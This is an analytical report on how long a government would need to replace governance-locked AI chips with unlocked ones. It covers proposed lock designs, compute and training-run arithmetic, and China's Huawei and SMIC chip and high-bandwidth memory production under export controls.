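# How long a government would need to replace locked AI chips with unlocked ones

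## Governance locks on AI chips and what replacing locked chips involves

A governance lock is a mechanism in or around an AI chip that stops or limits the chip's operation unless an outside party authorises it. Researchers have proposed such locks for chips in large data centres, mostly to enforce export rules or an international agreement on AI. More ambitious versions require several keyholders (people, companies or states) to agree before the chips run, so that no single government can use a large cluster against the wishes of the others.

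A government might come to reject those terms, or it might seize a data centre and find the chips inside useless without the keyholders' signatures. Either way, it could try to replace the computing power with unlocked chips by making them, drawing on stockpiles, smuggling them in or forcing the seized ones back into service. Rebuild time is the time from losing the use of locked compute to having a stated amount of unlocked compute installed, powered and running. Keyholders who refuse to sign can hold a government back only for that long.

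### The hardware

An AI chip, or accelerator, is an assembly of several parts. The logic die, a piece of silicon at its centre, does the arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. A factory joins the die and memory on a common base to form a package. Server makers mount several packages, often eight, in one machine with ordinary processors and network cards. A cluster is a large number of these servers, wired together closely enough to work on a single job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists large HBM capacity and specialised multiplying circuits as features inspectors could use to tell an AI chip from an ordinary one.

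Very few firms can make AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for fabrication, and ASML and a few others for the manufacturing equipment. This concentration makes locks conceivable, because a handful of companies could build them into every new chip. It also means that a government cut off from those companies cannot simply order replacements.

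The common unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the rated arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. That speed is 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. The unit doesn't measure memory or networking, so 100,000 H100e of older or weaker chips may do less useful work than 100,000 H100s.

### The proposed locks

The simplest proposal is an operating licence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a security module on the chip that checks for a licence key and blocks the chip if the key has lapsed. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the key periodically. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a metered version, in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes and slows down or switches off once it has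 done the authorised amount of work.

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a more elaborate design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). Each accelerator and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, of open-source design, that handled all data to and from the accelerator. The second processor could therefore do more than switch the accelerator on or off. For example, it could cap the total computation in a training run or the number of chips in a cluster. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and blow microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. The second processor would accept new rules only as firmware updates signed by k out of n authorised parties. It would block the accelerator if no valid update arrived within a set interval, which is three months in the paper's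 example.

If authorising chips requires signatures from k of n keyholders, and k is at least two, a government that holds one key cannot authorise its own chips. Stopping the chips requires n − k + 1 keyholders to refuse, which is three out of five if three signatures suffice, but only one if all five must sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals in which any signatory can halt the others by withholding its key. This amounts to requiring every keyholder to sign, so one obstructive keyholder can shut down everybody's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would have the power to set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

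Petrie and colleagues also suggest protecting owners by letting chips always fall back to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size. With that limit, a government whose keyholders withdrew would still have many small clusters, but no large one. The fallback would weaken security, because a vulnerability in that version would stay open unless users cooperated in fixing it (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025).

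A year after the interim report, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed moving the lock into the logic die itself. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or routing data. Each block generates a random number, which the authorising party signs and returns as a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and spoils the chip's computations. A block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. To guard against theft of the signing keys, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in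 using them.

The two designs would give a government different amounts of time before its chips stopped working. With a three-month update interval, chips would run for up to three months after the keyholders stopped signing updates. Petrie's licences might last only days, and the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so if a data centre lost electricity during a seizure, its chips would need new licences to work again.

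AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes mutual locking most fully, in a scenario it recommends and calls Plan A. Under that plan, as Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* summarises it, American chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. Each country also puts its data centres within easy reach of the other's forces, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that the other can stop them by force as well as by cutting off the messages.

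Very little of this exists. CNAS reported in January 2024 that Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already sold chips with many of the necessary features, such as checks that only approved firmware loads, and that some firms used hardware operating licences commercially. The chipmakers did not design these features to withstand a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them. In December 2024 it found no widely deployed means of stopping an unauthorised user from running an exported AI chip. Petrie and colleagues described a flexHEG prototype in progress, made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit and not meant to meet the full security requirements. The embedded off-switch exists only as a design, and Plan A is a scenario. In July 2026, Finke still treated infrastructure for mutual shutdown as something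 to hope for and assumed that signatories would lack it. Nvidia's location tool and the pending US bills mainly concern where chips are. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that any large cluster uses a multi-keyholder lock.

It is also unclear how well the locks would resist a state. Petrie mainly considers an adversary with far less power, a secret private project with about $1 billion. He uses the term "ambitious" threat model for the harder case, in which a government openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. Whether seized chips count towards a rebuild depends on how well the locks hold up in that case.

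### Three targets

Estimating how long a government would need to replace locked chips requires first specifying how much compute it would replace. That amount depends on what the government wants to use the compute for.

It may want to repeat a past frontier training run. Developers measure such runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Suppose a government has 100,000 H100e and gets 40% of their rated speed, the rest going to waits for data and for other chips. Then:

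- speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- length of the run: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.26 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 146 days

Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take 293 days with 50,000 H100e and four years with 10,000, so the number of chips a government needs depends on how long it will wait. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needed for 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, so 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts.

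The assumed chip speed is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* makes the same kind of calculation for an American national project and gets about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP from 27 million H100e in 100 days. That is nearly 1,300 TFLOP/s per chip, more than the H100's rated 16-bit speed, so the calculation presumably uses numbers shorter than 16 bits, which the chip processes faster. At that speed, the Grok 4 run would take about 45 days. The assumption of 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization is more cautious.

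A government may instead want only to run a model whose weights it already holds. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so a government that has a copy of them can skip the training. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so two eight-chip servers can hold one copy with some room to spare, and 10,000 chips can hold 625 copies. A government would need a few copies to serve a team of weapons designers and a great many to serve a national economy. It would also need weights that work on unlocked chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a possible flexHEG rule that encrypts weights so that they work only on other flexHEG devices. Under that rule, a government would lose its models along with its chips unless it had copied the weights out beforehand.

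The most demanding aim is to keep pace with the world frontier. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If the need for chips rose fourfold a year, a requirement of 100,000 H100e would be 400,000 after one year and 1.6 million after two. Today's frontier requirement is already much higher than 100,000. Finke assumes that one current frontier run uses roughly a single gigawatt-scale data centre, and a gigawatt can power about 830,000 H100s. Stockpiles are a poor way to meet a rising requirement because companies must keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025).

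CNAS notes that the hardware needed for a fixed capability, by contrast, falls steadily as chips and algorithms improve, so a government that waits needs less of it.

### The accounting

All quantities below are in H100e, and t is the time since the government lost its locked compute. The unlocked stock is

U(t) = S(t) + D(t) + M(t) + R(t)

where S is the surviving old stock (unlocked chips that were already in the country, including any hidden or stored ones, less those that have failed), D is domestic output since the loss, M is smuggled chips and R is locked chips that engineers have put back to use. Parts stockpiled before a cut-off enter D when a factory turns them into working chips. Let N(t) be the requirement and P(t) the number of H100e for which there are buildings and power. Rebuild time is then the earliest t at which both U(t) and P(t) are at least N(t).

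To illustrate how far apart the targets are, this hypothetical government starts from nothing, adds a total of 10,000 H100e a month from all sources, and has enough power to run every chip.

| Target | Requirement, N(t) | Rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| Run 625 copies of a held model | 10,000 H100e, constant | 1 month |
| Repeat a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 146 days | 100,000 H100e, constant | 10 months |
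| Reach the same capability while the need halves each year | 100,000 H100e, falling | about 7 months |
| Keep pace with the frontier | 100,000 H100e, rising fourfold a year | never |

In the last row, the stock comes closest to the requirement around month nine, when it reaches just under a third of it, and then falls further behind. The government would need to produce about 31,400 H100e a month to match the rising requirement even once, and if output stayed at that rate, the stock would immediately fall short again. To keep matching the requirement, production itself would have to grow about as fast as the frontier.

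Rebuild time also excludes the training run needed to produce a finished model. In the second row, training adds almost five months, which brings the total to nearly 15. But a government in a hurry would start training as soon as its first chips arrived. If it could use each new chip on arrival, it would complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 9.8 months, just before the hundred-thousandth chip was in place. No real run would add new hardware that smoothly, so the true figure lies between 9.8 and nearly 15 months.

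The surviving stock may matter more than anything a government does afterwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) judges tracking the production of new chips considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. These chips have many owners in many countries, but together they are ten times the number in the Grok 4 example.

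Plan A would leave some of this stock in place on purpose. Both sides keep agreed "cold storage" stashes to use if the deal fails; in Forethought's account the United States has 80% of this compute, China 8% and the rest of the world 12%. For any purpose its stash can serve, a government would need little more time than it takes to plug the chips in. Secretly diverted chips would shorten the rebuild in the same way. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of world compute. Half a percent of 20.2 million chips is about 100,000, again enough for the Grok 4 run if the chips average one H100e each. The scenario is set in the 2030s, when the world stock would be far larger, so 0.5% would be more chips than this. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the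 covert-project modelling as a current best guess with "substantial uncertainty".

A country's domestic chip output depends on whether its factories survive and who controls them. Forethought argues that destroying a defector's data centres achieves little if its chip factories remain, because it can quickly rebuild. The draft treaty's commentary raises the concern that a country could join an agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw. One partial remedy is to lock production as well. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the machines used to make guarantee processors could require an international representative's authorisation before producing any other design. This scheme would not cover a country's ordinary chip factories.

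### Published estimates

No one appears to have published an estimate of rebuild time in this sense. The nearest term in the literature, "breakout time", comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, applies the term to compute and defines it as the time an actor would take to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. It lists as open questions how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip, given different states of their supply chains, and how long a state would need to build covert data centres, given its existing capacity and various hardware locks.

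In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower six months behind, and calculates how long the follower would take to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed work. It would take 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years in, because both sides' installed compute keeps doubling every six months while their AI capability stands still. The inputs are illustrative and come partly from the AI Futures Project's own judgments. The follower in this model keeps its chips throughout. A government under a working lock would first have to replace its chips, so its total delay would be longer than Gan's figures unless replacement and catch-up overlapped.

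Finke's estimate covers the last stage of a rebuild, constructing facilities for the chips. He considers a state outside an agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build. From Epoch AI's data, he takes 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, and about four months as the fastest completed build of any frontier data centre so far. He therefore recommends that signatories be required to give only four months' notice to withdraw, which is short enough for them to respond before such a state could catch up. Clusters of 5,000 chips might be housed sooner, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that many existing data centres already have enough power for one.

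## Huawei and SMIC's production of AI processors under export controls

Finke's estimate covers a state that already has its chips. The best evidence on how long it takes to make them comes from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and have kept SMIC from buying the most advanced manufacturing machines. The two firms have since built a replacement supply with government support and a huge home market, so few other countries could expect to do it faster.

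### From the loss of TSMC to the Ascend 960

In 2020, Huawei launched the Kirin 9000, the last phone processor it could openly order from TSMC. Phones with new Kirin chips did not return to the market until August 2023, according to *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. SMIC made the new chips on a 7 nm-class process. The gap lasted about three years, even though the chip was small and Huawei could turn to an established factory.

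Shipments of Huawei's AI chips seem to have recovered almost as quickly, but much of the silicon still came from TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them the 910B model. In 2025 the main product was the 910C, which puts two logic dies in one package. Huawei had obtained millions of TSMC dies through a shell company, and Patel and colleagues judge that output would have been far lower without them. They expected SMIC to make enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, which puts large-scale domestic production of the logic dies about five years after the cut-off.

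The Ascend 950, the 2026 generation, relies on SMIC much more heavily. Huawei sells two versions with the same logic. The 950PR has slower, more plentiful memory and suits processing the user's prompt, the first stage of running a model. It was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The 950DT has faster memory for generating text and for training. Huawei had planned it for the fourth quarter, but large deployments began in August, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. After a new round of American controls in November, some customers placing orders had to accept delivery in the second half of 2027.

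Huawei has also moved up its next generation of chips. The 960DT, originally due in late 2027, should now go on sale in the first quarter of that year, and the 960PR in the third, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with roughly double the computing power of the one before. These are launch dates, and large volumes can come months later, as they did with the 950.

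| What China lost | First replacement | Replacement in volume |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's factories, 2020 | Phone processors in August 2023, after about 3 years | AI logic dies in 2025–26, after 5 to 6 years |
| Foreign HBM, December 2024 | Ascend 950DT with Huawei-designed memory in August 2026, after about 20 months | Not yet; memory is the main limit on output |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | None in production | None |

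If China lost its AI chips tomorrow, it would have to wait for wafers to pass through its existing 7 nm lines, but it would not have to develop the process again. A country without such lines should expect to need at least the full five to six years, and it could need longer if it lacks the trained engineers and imported machines that SMIC started with.

### Making 7 nm chips without extreme-ultraviolet light

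A chipmaker builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. TSMC's newest processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres. Its best machines are immersion scanners, which hold water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns.

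*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, explains that an immersion scanner can print features for a 28 nm-class chip in one exposure. To reach 7 nm, SMIC uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern for each of the densest layers across several masks and exposes the layer several times. Each exposure needs its own processing and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Because each wafer needs more exposures, the same scanner finishes fewer wafers, and every extra step is another chance to ruin one. An anonymous industry expert told the Russian outlet The Insider, in *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*, that making 5 to 7 nm chips this way costs several times as much as making them with EUV.

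SMIC's chips are also less dense than TSMC's. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its newest chips, fits about 224 million. A Chinese designer who wants to match the number of transistors on an Nvidia die therefore needs about twice the silicon area. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%.

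Larger dies are much harder to make without a fault. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² and assumes a yield of 70%. Then:

- defect density: 0.70 = e^(−137 × D), so D = 0.357 ÷ 137 ≈ 0.0026 per mm²
- yield of an 800 mm² die: e^(−0.0026 × 800) = e^(−2.08) ≈ 0.12, or 12%

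The same density gives the yields below for Huawei's AI chips. The counts assume a standard 300 mm wafer and ignore the partial dies lost at its edge.

| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (Kirin 9020) | 137 mm² | 70% | 516 | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | 177 | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | 106 | 19 |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 mm² | 12% | 88 | 11 |

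This probably explains why Huawei shrank its dies when it moved from TSMC's silicon to SMIC's. Both the 910C and the 950 use two dies per package, so at this defect density, one wafer yields enough good dies for about nine 910Cs or thirty-one 950s. The 70% yield is an assumption. Designers can also switch off faulty sections of a large die and sell the rest, so there may be more usable AI dies than the formula predicts.

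### Capacity and cycle time

Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced nodes (7 nm and below) would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative, but other reporting suggests lower capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from about 20,000.

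Huawei is also equipping its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost none. It set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Tom's Hardware reports that two plants dedicated to Huawei could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now, although the plants' ownership is unclear.

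Analysts disagree about how much SMIC's capacity limits production. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, leaving memory as the limit. Liang and Li regard SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity across all its processes in the third quarter of 2026 (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expects a severe shortage from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028 (Global Times, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*).

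Patel and colleagues' view is more relevant to a government in an emergency because a government, unlike a company, can order a full factory to drop other work rather than wait its turn. Huawei's phone chips also use advanced capacity, and Patel and colleagues point out that if Huawei made fewer phones, other Chinese phone makers could fill the gap with processors from TSMC.

Such a government would need few wafers relative to SMIC's capacity. A 950DT has about half the rated speed of an H100, so matching the 100,000 H100e in the earlier Grok 4 example would take 200,000 950DTs, or 400,000 good dies. If a fifth of the packages fail in assembly, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, it would take 500,000 dies. At 62 good dies per wafer, that is about 8,000 wafers, which SMIC could produce in four days at 60,000 wafers a month, or 12 days at 20,000. If the yield were a third as high, production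 would take no more than about five weeks. Chips for a gigawatt-scale data centre, about 830,000 H100e, would take a little over a month of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity.

Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. SMIC has less experience with such processes and more trouble getting equipment. Multipatterning with DUV light can't explain the whole difference, because TSMC's original 7 nm process used it too.

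If a government switched a phone-chip line to Ascends on the day it lost its locked compute, it would get no new chips for about eight months. The full 100,000 H100e could then follow within weeks, provided there was enough HBM for the dies. A line that already made Ascends would have up to eight months of part-finished wafers and could keep delivering from the first day. Domestic output D(t) therefore depends heavily on what the factories were making before the loss.

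### China's own lithography machines

SMIC's 5 to 7 nm production relies on imported ASML scanners. Patel and colleagues note that one model capable of 7 nm work, the NXT:1980, could still legally be exported to China in 2025, even to some SMIC sites. These scanners need parts and servicing, and a dispute serious enough for keyholders to withdraw their consent might also end that support. How long China could keep making chips would then depend partly on how soon it could build its own scanners.

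Chinese firms can already supply the simpler machines. Global Times reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) showed a new generation of scanners in November 2026 and said that factories had used several units to process more than 10 million wafers. These are dry scanners, which lack the water layer and do not print patterns fine enough for advanced AI chips.

China began making its own immersion scanners only in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The manufacturer, Shanghai Aishengna, is a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and a Huawei-linked start-up. It planned to make about five machines that year and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the company had delivered the first five by the end of July and that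 chip factories had begun testing them. Reuters's source said the machines needed more testing and remained far behind ASML's. The expert quoted by The Insider was more sceptical, saying that SMEE had been promising a 28 nm scanner "in half a year" for about ten years.

Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and took three years to make its first deliveries, though its teams had already been working for years before that. To make 7 nm chips, a 28 nm-class scanner must hold very tight alignment over many exposures, and Aishengna has not yet shown that its machines can do this. For now, the machines add little to output and serve as a backup in case ASML's support ends.

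EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine that was still years from production. In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company did not switch it on there, and that early versions of ASML's production machines had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which were still too weak for high-volume manufacturing. Langdao expects to need another three to five years, and a light source is only one part of a scanner. Epoch AI doubts that advanced Chinese lithography will arrive before 2030 and expects SMIC to stay at 5 to 7 nm until then.

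### Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

The speed of Huawei's Ascend chips relative to Nvidia's depends on the length of the numbers they process. With 8-bit numbers, common in training and running large models, Huawei's best chip of 2026, the 950DT, performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second. That is about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and performs about 1,979 trillion. The 950DT's memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second, is similar to the H100's. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations per second, almost seven times the 950DT's 2,000 trillion (Epoch AI).

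Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR higher than Epoch AI does, placing it between the H100 and its successor, the H200. That ranking makes sense only if it compares the 950PR's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, since the H100 generation has no native 4-bit mode. Epoch AI's lower figure is the better guide to how the chips compare at equal precision.

By one measure, Huawei's chips became less powerful when it moved to SMIC's dies. Epoch AI's production totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to roughly 0.8 H100e and a 950 to 0.5. The newer chip has 40% less logic silicon. Unlike the 910C, however, it supports 8-bit numbers, so the loss is smaller for work that can use them.

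The 950DT runs models better than its arithmetic speed suggests, because generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth. In measurements that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026, each 950DT generated text at about 30% of the speed of a GB200, one of Nvidia's current chips, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 17% of the GB200's (TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). DeepSeek ran the tests itself, using a model and software it had tuned for the chip. Counting Ascends in H100e may therefore understate what they can do for a government that only wants to run weights it already holds.

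Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips into one unit with its fastest wiring. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks but draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, is meant to link 8,192 chips. At half an H100 each, they total about 4,100 H100e, so the Grok 4 example would need about 24 SuperPoDs. In September, Huawei said clusters could soon reach 100,000 chips (The Straits Times).

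How well linked chips work together depends on more than their number. In Nvidia's 72-chip unit and in the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't provide that for 8,192 chips. According to Epoch AI, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks make a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. The advertised 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but traffic to a distant pod may have to queue on shared links. Software must therefore keep the heaviest communication between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements showing how often the software manages this.

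Huawei also plans to stack logic dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has begun mass-producing a phone chip that uses the technique, with a claimed 53.5% gain in transistor density (Global Times). Stacking is much harder for AI chips because their dies are larger and a two-layer stack works only if both dies work. At the defect density used above, about half the stacks of 137 mm² dies would work, but fewer than 2% of those with 800 mm² dies would. Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030 and thinks Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until then.

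### Whether Ascend chips can train frontier models

Training demands more of software than running a finished model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, for weeks or months, and one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others. Developers program Nvidia's chips through a mature platform called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI judges that it is still years behind. Code for earlier Ascend chips was hard to write and incompatible with programs for Nvidia chips. The Ascend 950 adds circuits that support CUDA's way of running programs, but they take up some of the die area.

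Better software can make the same chips much faster. Before DeepSeek's December figures, rewriting low-level code and spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32 increased the text each 950DT generated per second 2.75-fold (TecnoAndroid). A government with newly made chips but without engineers who know them well would start from the earlier, lower speed.

The best-known evidence against training on Ascends is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on them. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help, but that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips without completing a run. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said only that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. The story comes from press and industry reports rather than from DeepSeek, and neither account explains what went wrong. The attempt also predates the Ascend 950. It is good evidence that moving a large training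 run to Ascends was difficult in 2025, but it does little to show that such a move is impossible.

Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, adapted its GLM-5 model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's, according to the model's technical paper, *GLM-5* (2026). The paper says the team optimised everything from low-level routines to the software for running the model. This doesn't support the widely repeated claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, because adapting a model to run on a chip doesn't require training it there.

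Even if the story is true, GLM-5's training run was not frontier-scale by the standard used here. The paper gives 40 billion active parameters (the weights the model uses for each word or word fragment) and 28.5 trillion fragments of training text. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a standard approximation, gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 took over 70 times as much. One Atlas 950 SuperPoD could do the GLM-5 run in about 49 days at 40% of its rated speed. Huawei's researchers have also reported training the company's own Pangu models on thousands of Ascends, so training at that scale looks feasible. A run the size of Grok 4's would need two dozen SuperPoDs working together for about five months. If weaker software held the chips to 20% of their rated speed, the run would take almost ten months or need twice as many chips.

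Chinese developers' choices suggest that they still see a problem with training on domestic chips. In September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories were training largely on Nvidia chips and using domestic ones mainly to run the trained models (The Straits Times). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, about 80,000 H100e, to run its models rather than train them. In early December, Huawei was still testing the SuperPoDs it intends mainly for training, with volume deliveries due at the end of the year or in early 2027 (聯合新聞網).

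## Chinese high-bandwidth memory and the limit on total output

DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 950DTs, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. SMIC could supply logic dies for many more. But each 950DT also needs four stacks of HBM, and Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce them.

### How HBM is made and why AI chips need it

HBM is made by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through a DRAM wafer and fills them with copper so signals and power can pass between layers. It then grinds the wafer down to a few tens of microns, cuts it into dies and joins eight or more of them with tiny solder bumps. In the finished package, thousands of short wires link the stacks to the logic die, far more than a circuit board could carry between a processor and conventional memory.

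AI chips need all these wires because they have to read a language model's weights out of memory for each new word or word fragment the model writes. A model with 40 billion weights at one byte each takes up 40 gigabytes. The 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second, can read those weights 100 times a second, while the 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes a second, can read them 40 times. Faster arithmetic would not help either chip write faster for a single user. Reading a prompt puts less demand on memory, because the chip can process thousands of words in one pass through the weights.

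A single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer is added successfully 95% of the time, 66% of eight-layer stacks work (0.95⁸). At 85% per layer, only 27% do. These per-layer rates are illustrative, but the results are close to the real yields of Korean and Chinese producers. About 70% of the HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, made by the market leader, SK Hynix, is usable, compared with only 20% to 30% at CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker (The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). Taller stacks fail more often, and at 85% per layer only 14% of twelve-layer stacks would work. This may be why Epoch AI expects the 950DTs of 2026 to carry four eight-layer stacks, 96 gigabytes in all, rather than the 144 gigabytes Huawei also advertises.

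### From a shortage of logic to a shortage of memory

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was already limiting Huawei's chip output in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected the company to ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, although SMIC could make dies for almost twice as many. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 910Cs if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM, and more than five million if it could buy all the HBM it wanted. They also note that in trade talks with Washington, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM but not for access to TSMC or to better lithography machines.

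Prices in 2026 also suggest that HBM is scarce. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% above its price two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). A 950PR card cost a little over 80,000 yuan. The two cards have the same logic dies, so most of the price difference probably reflects the memory and the demand for it. Chinese chipmakers that buy foreign HBM on the grey market typically pay several times the normal price.

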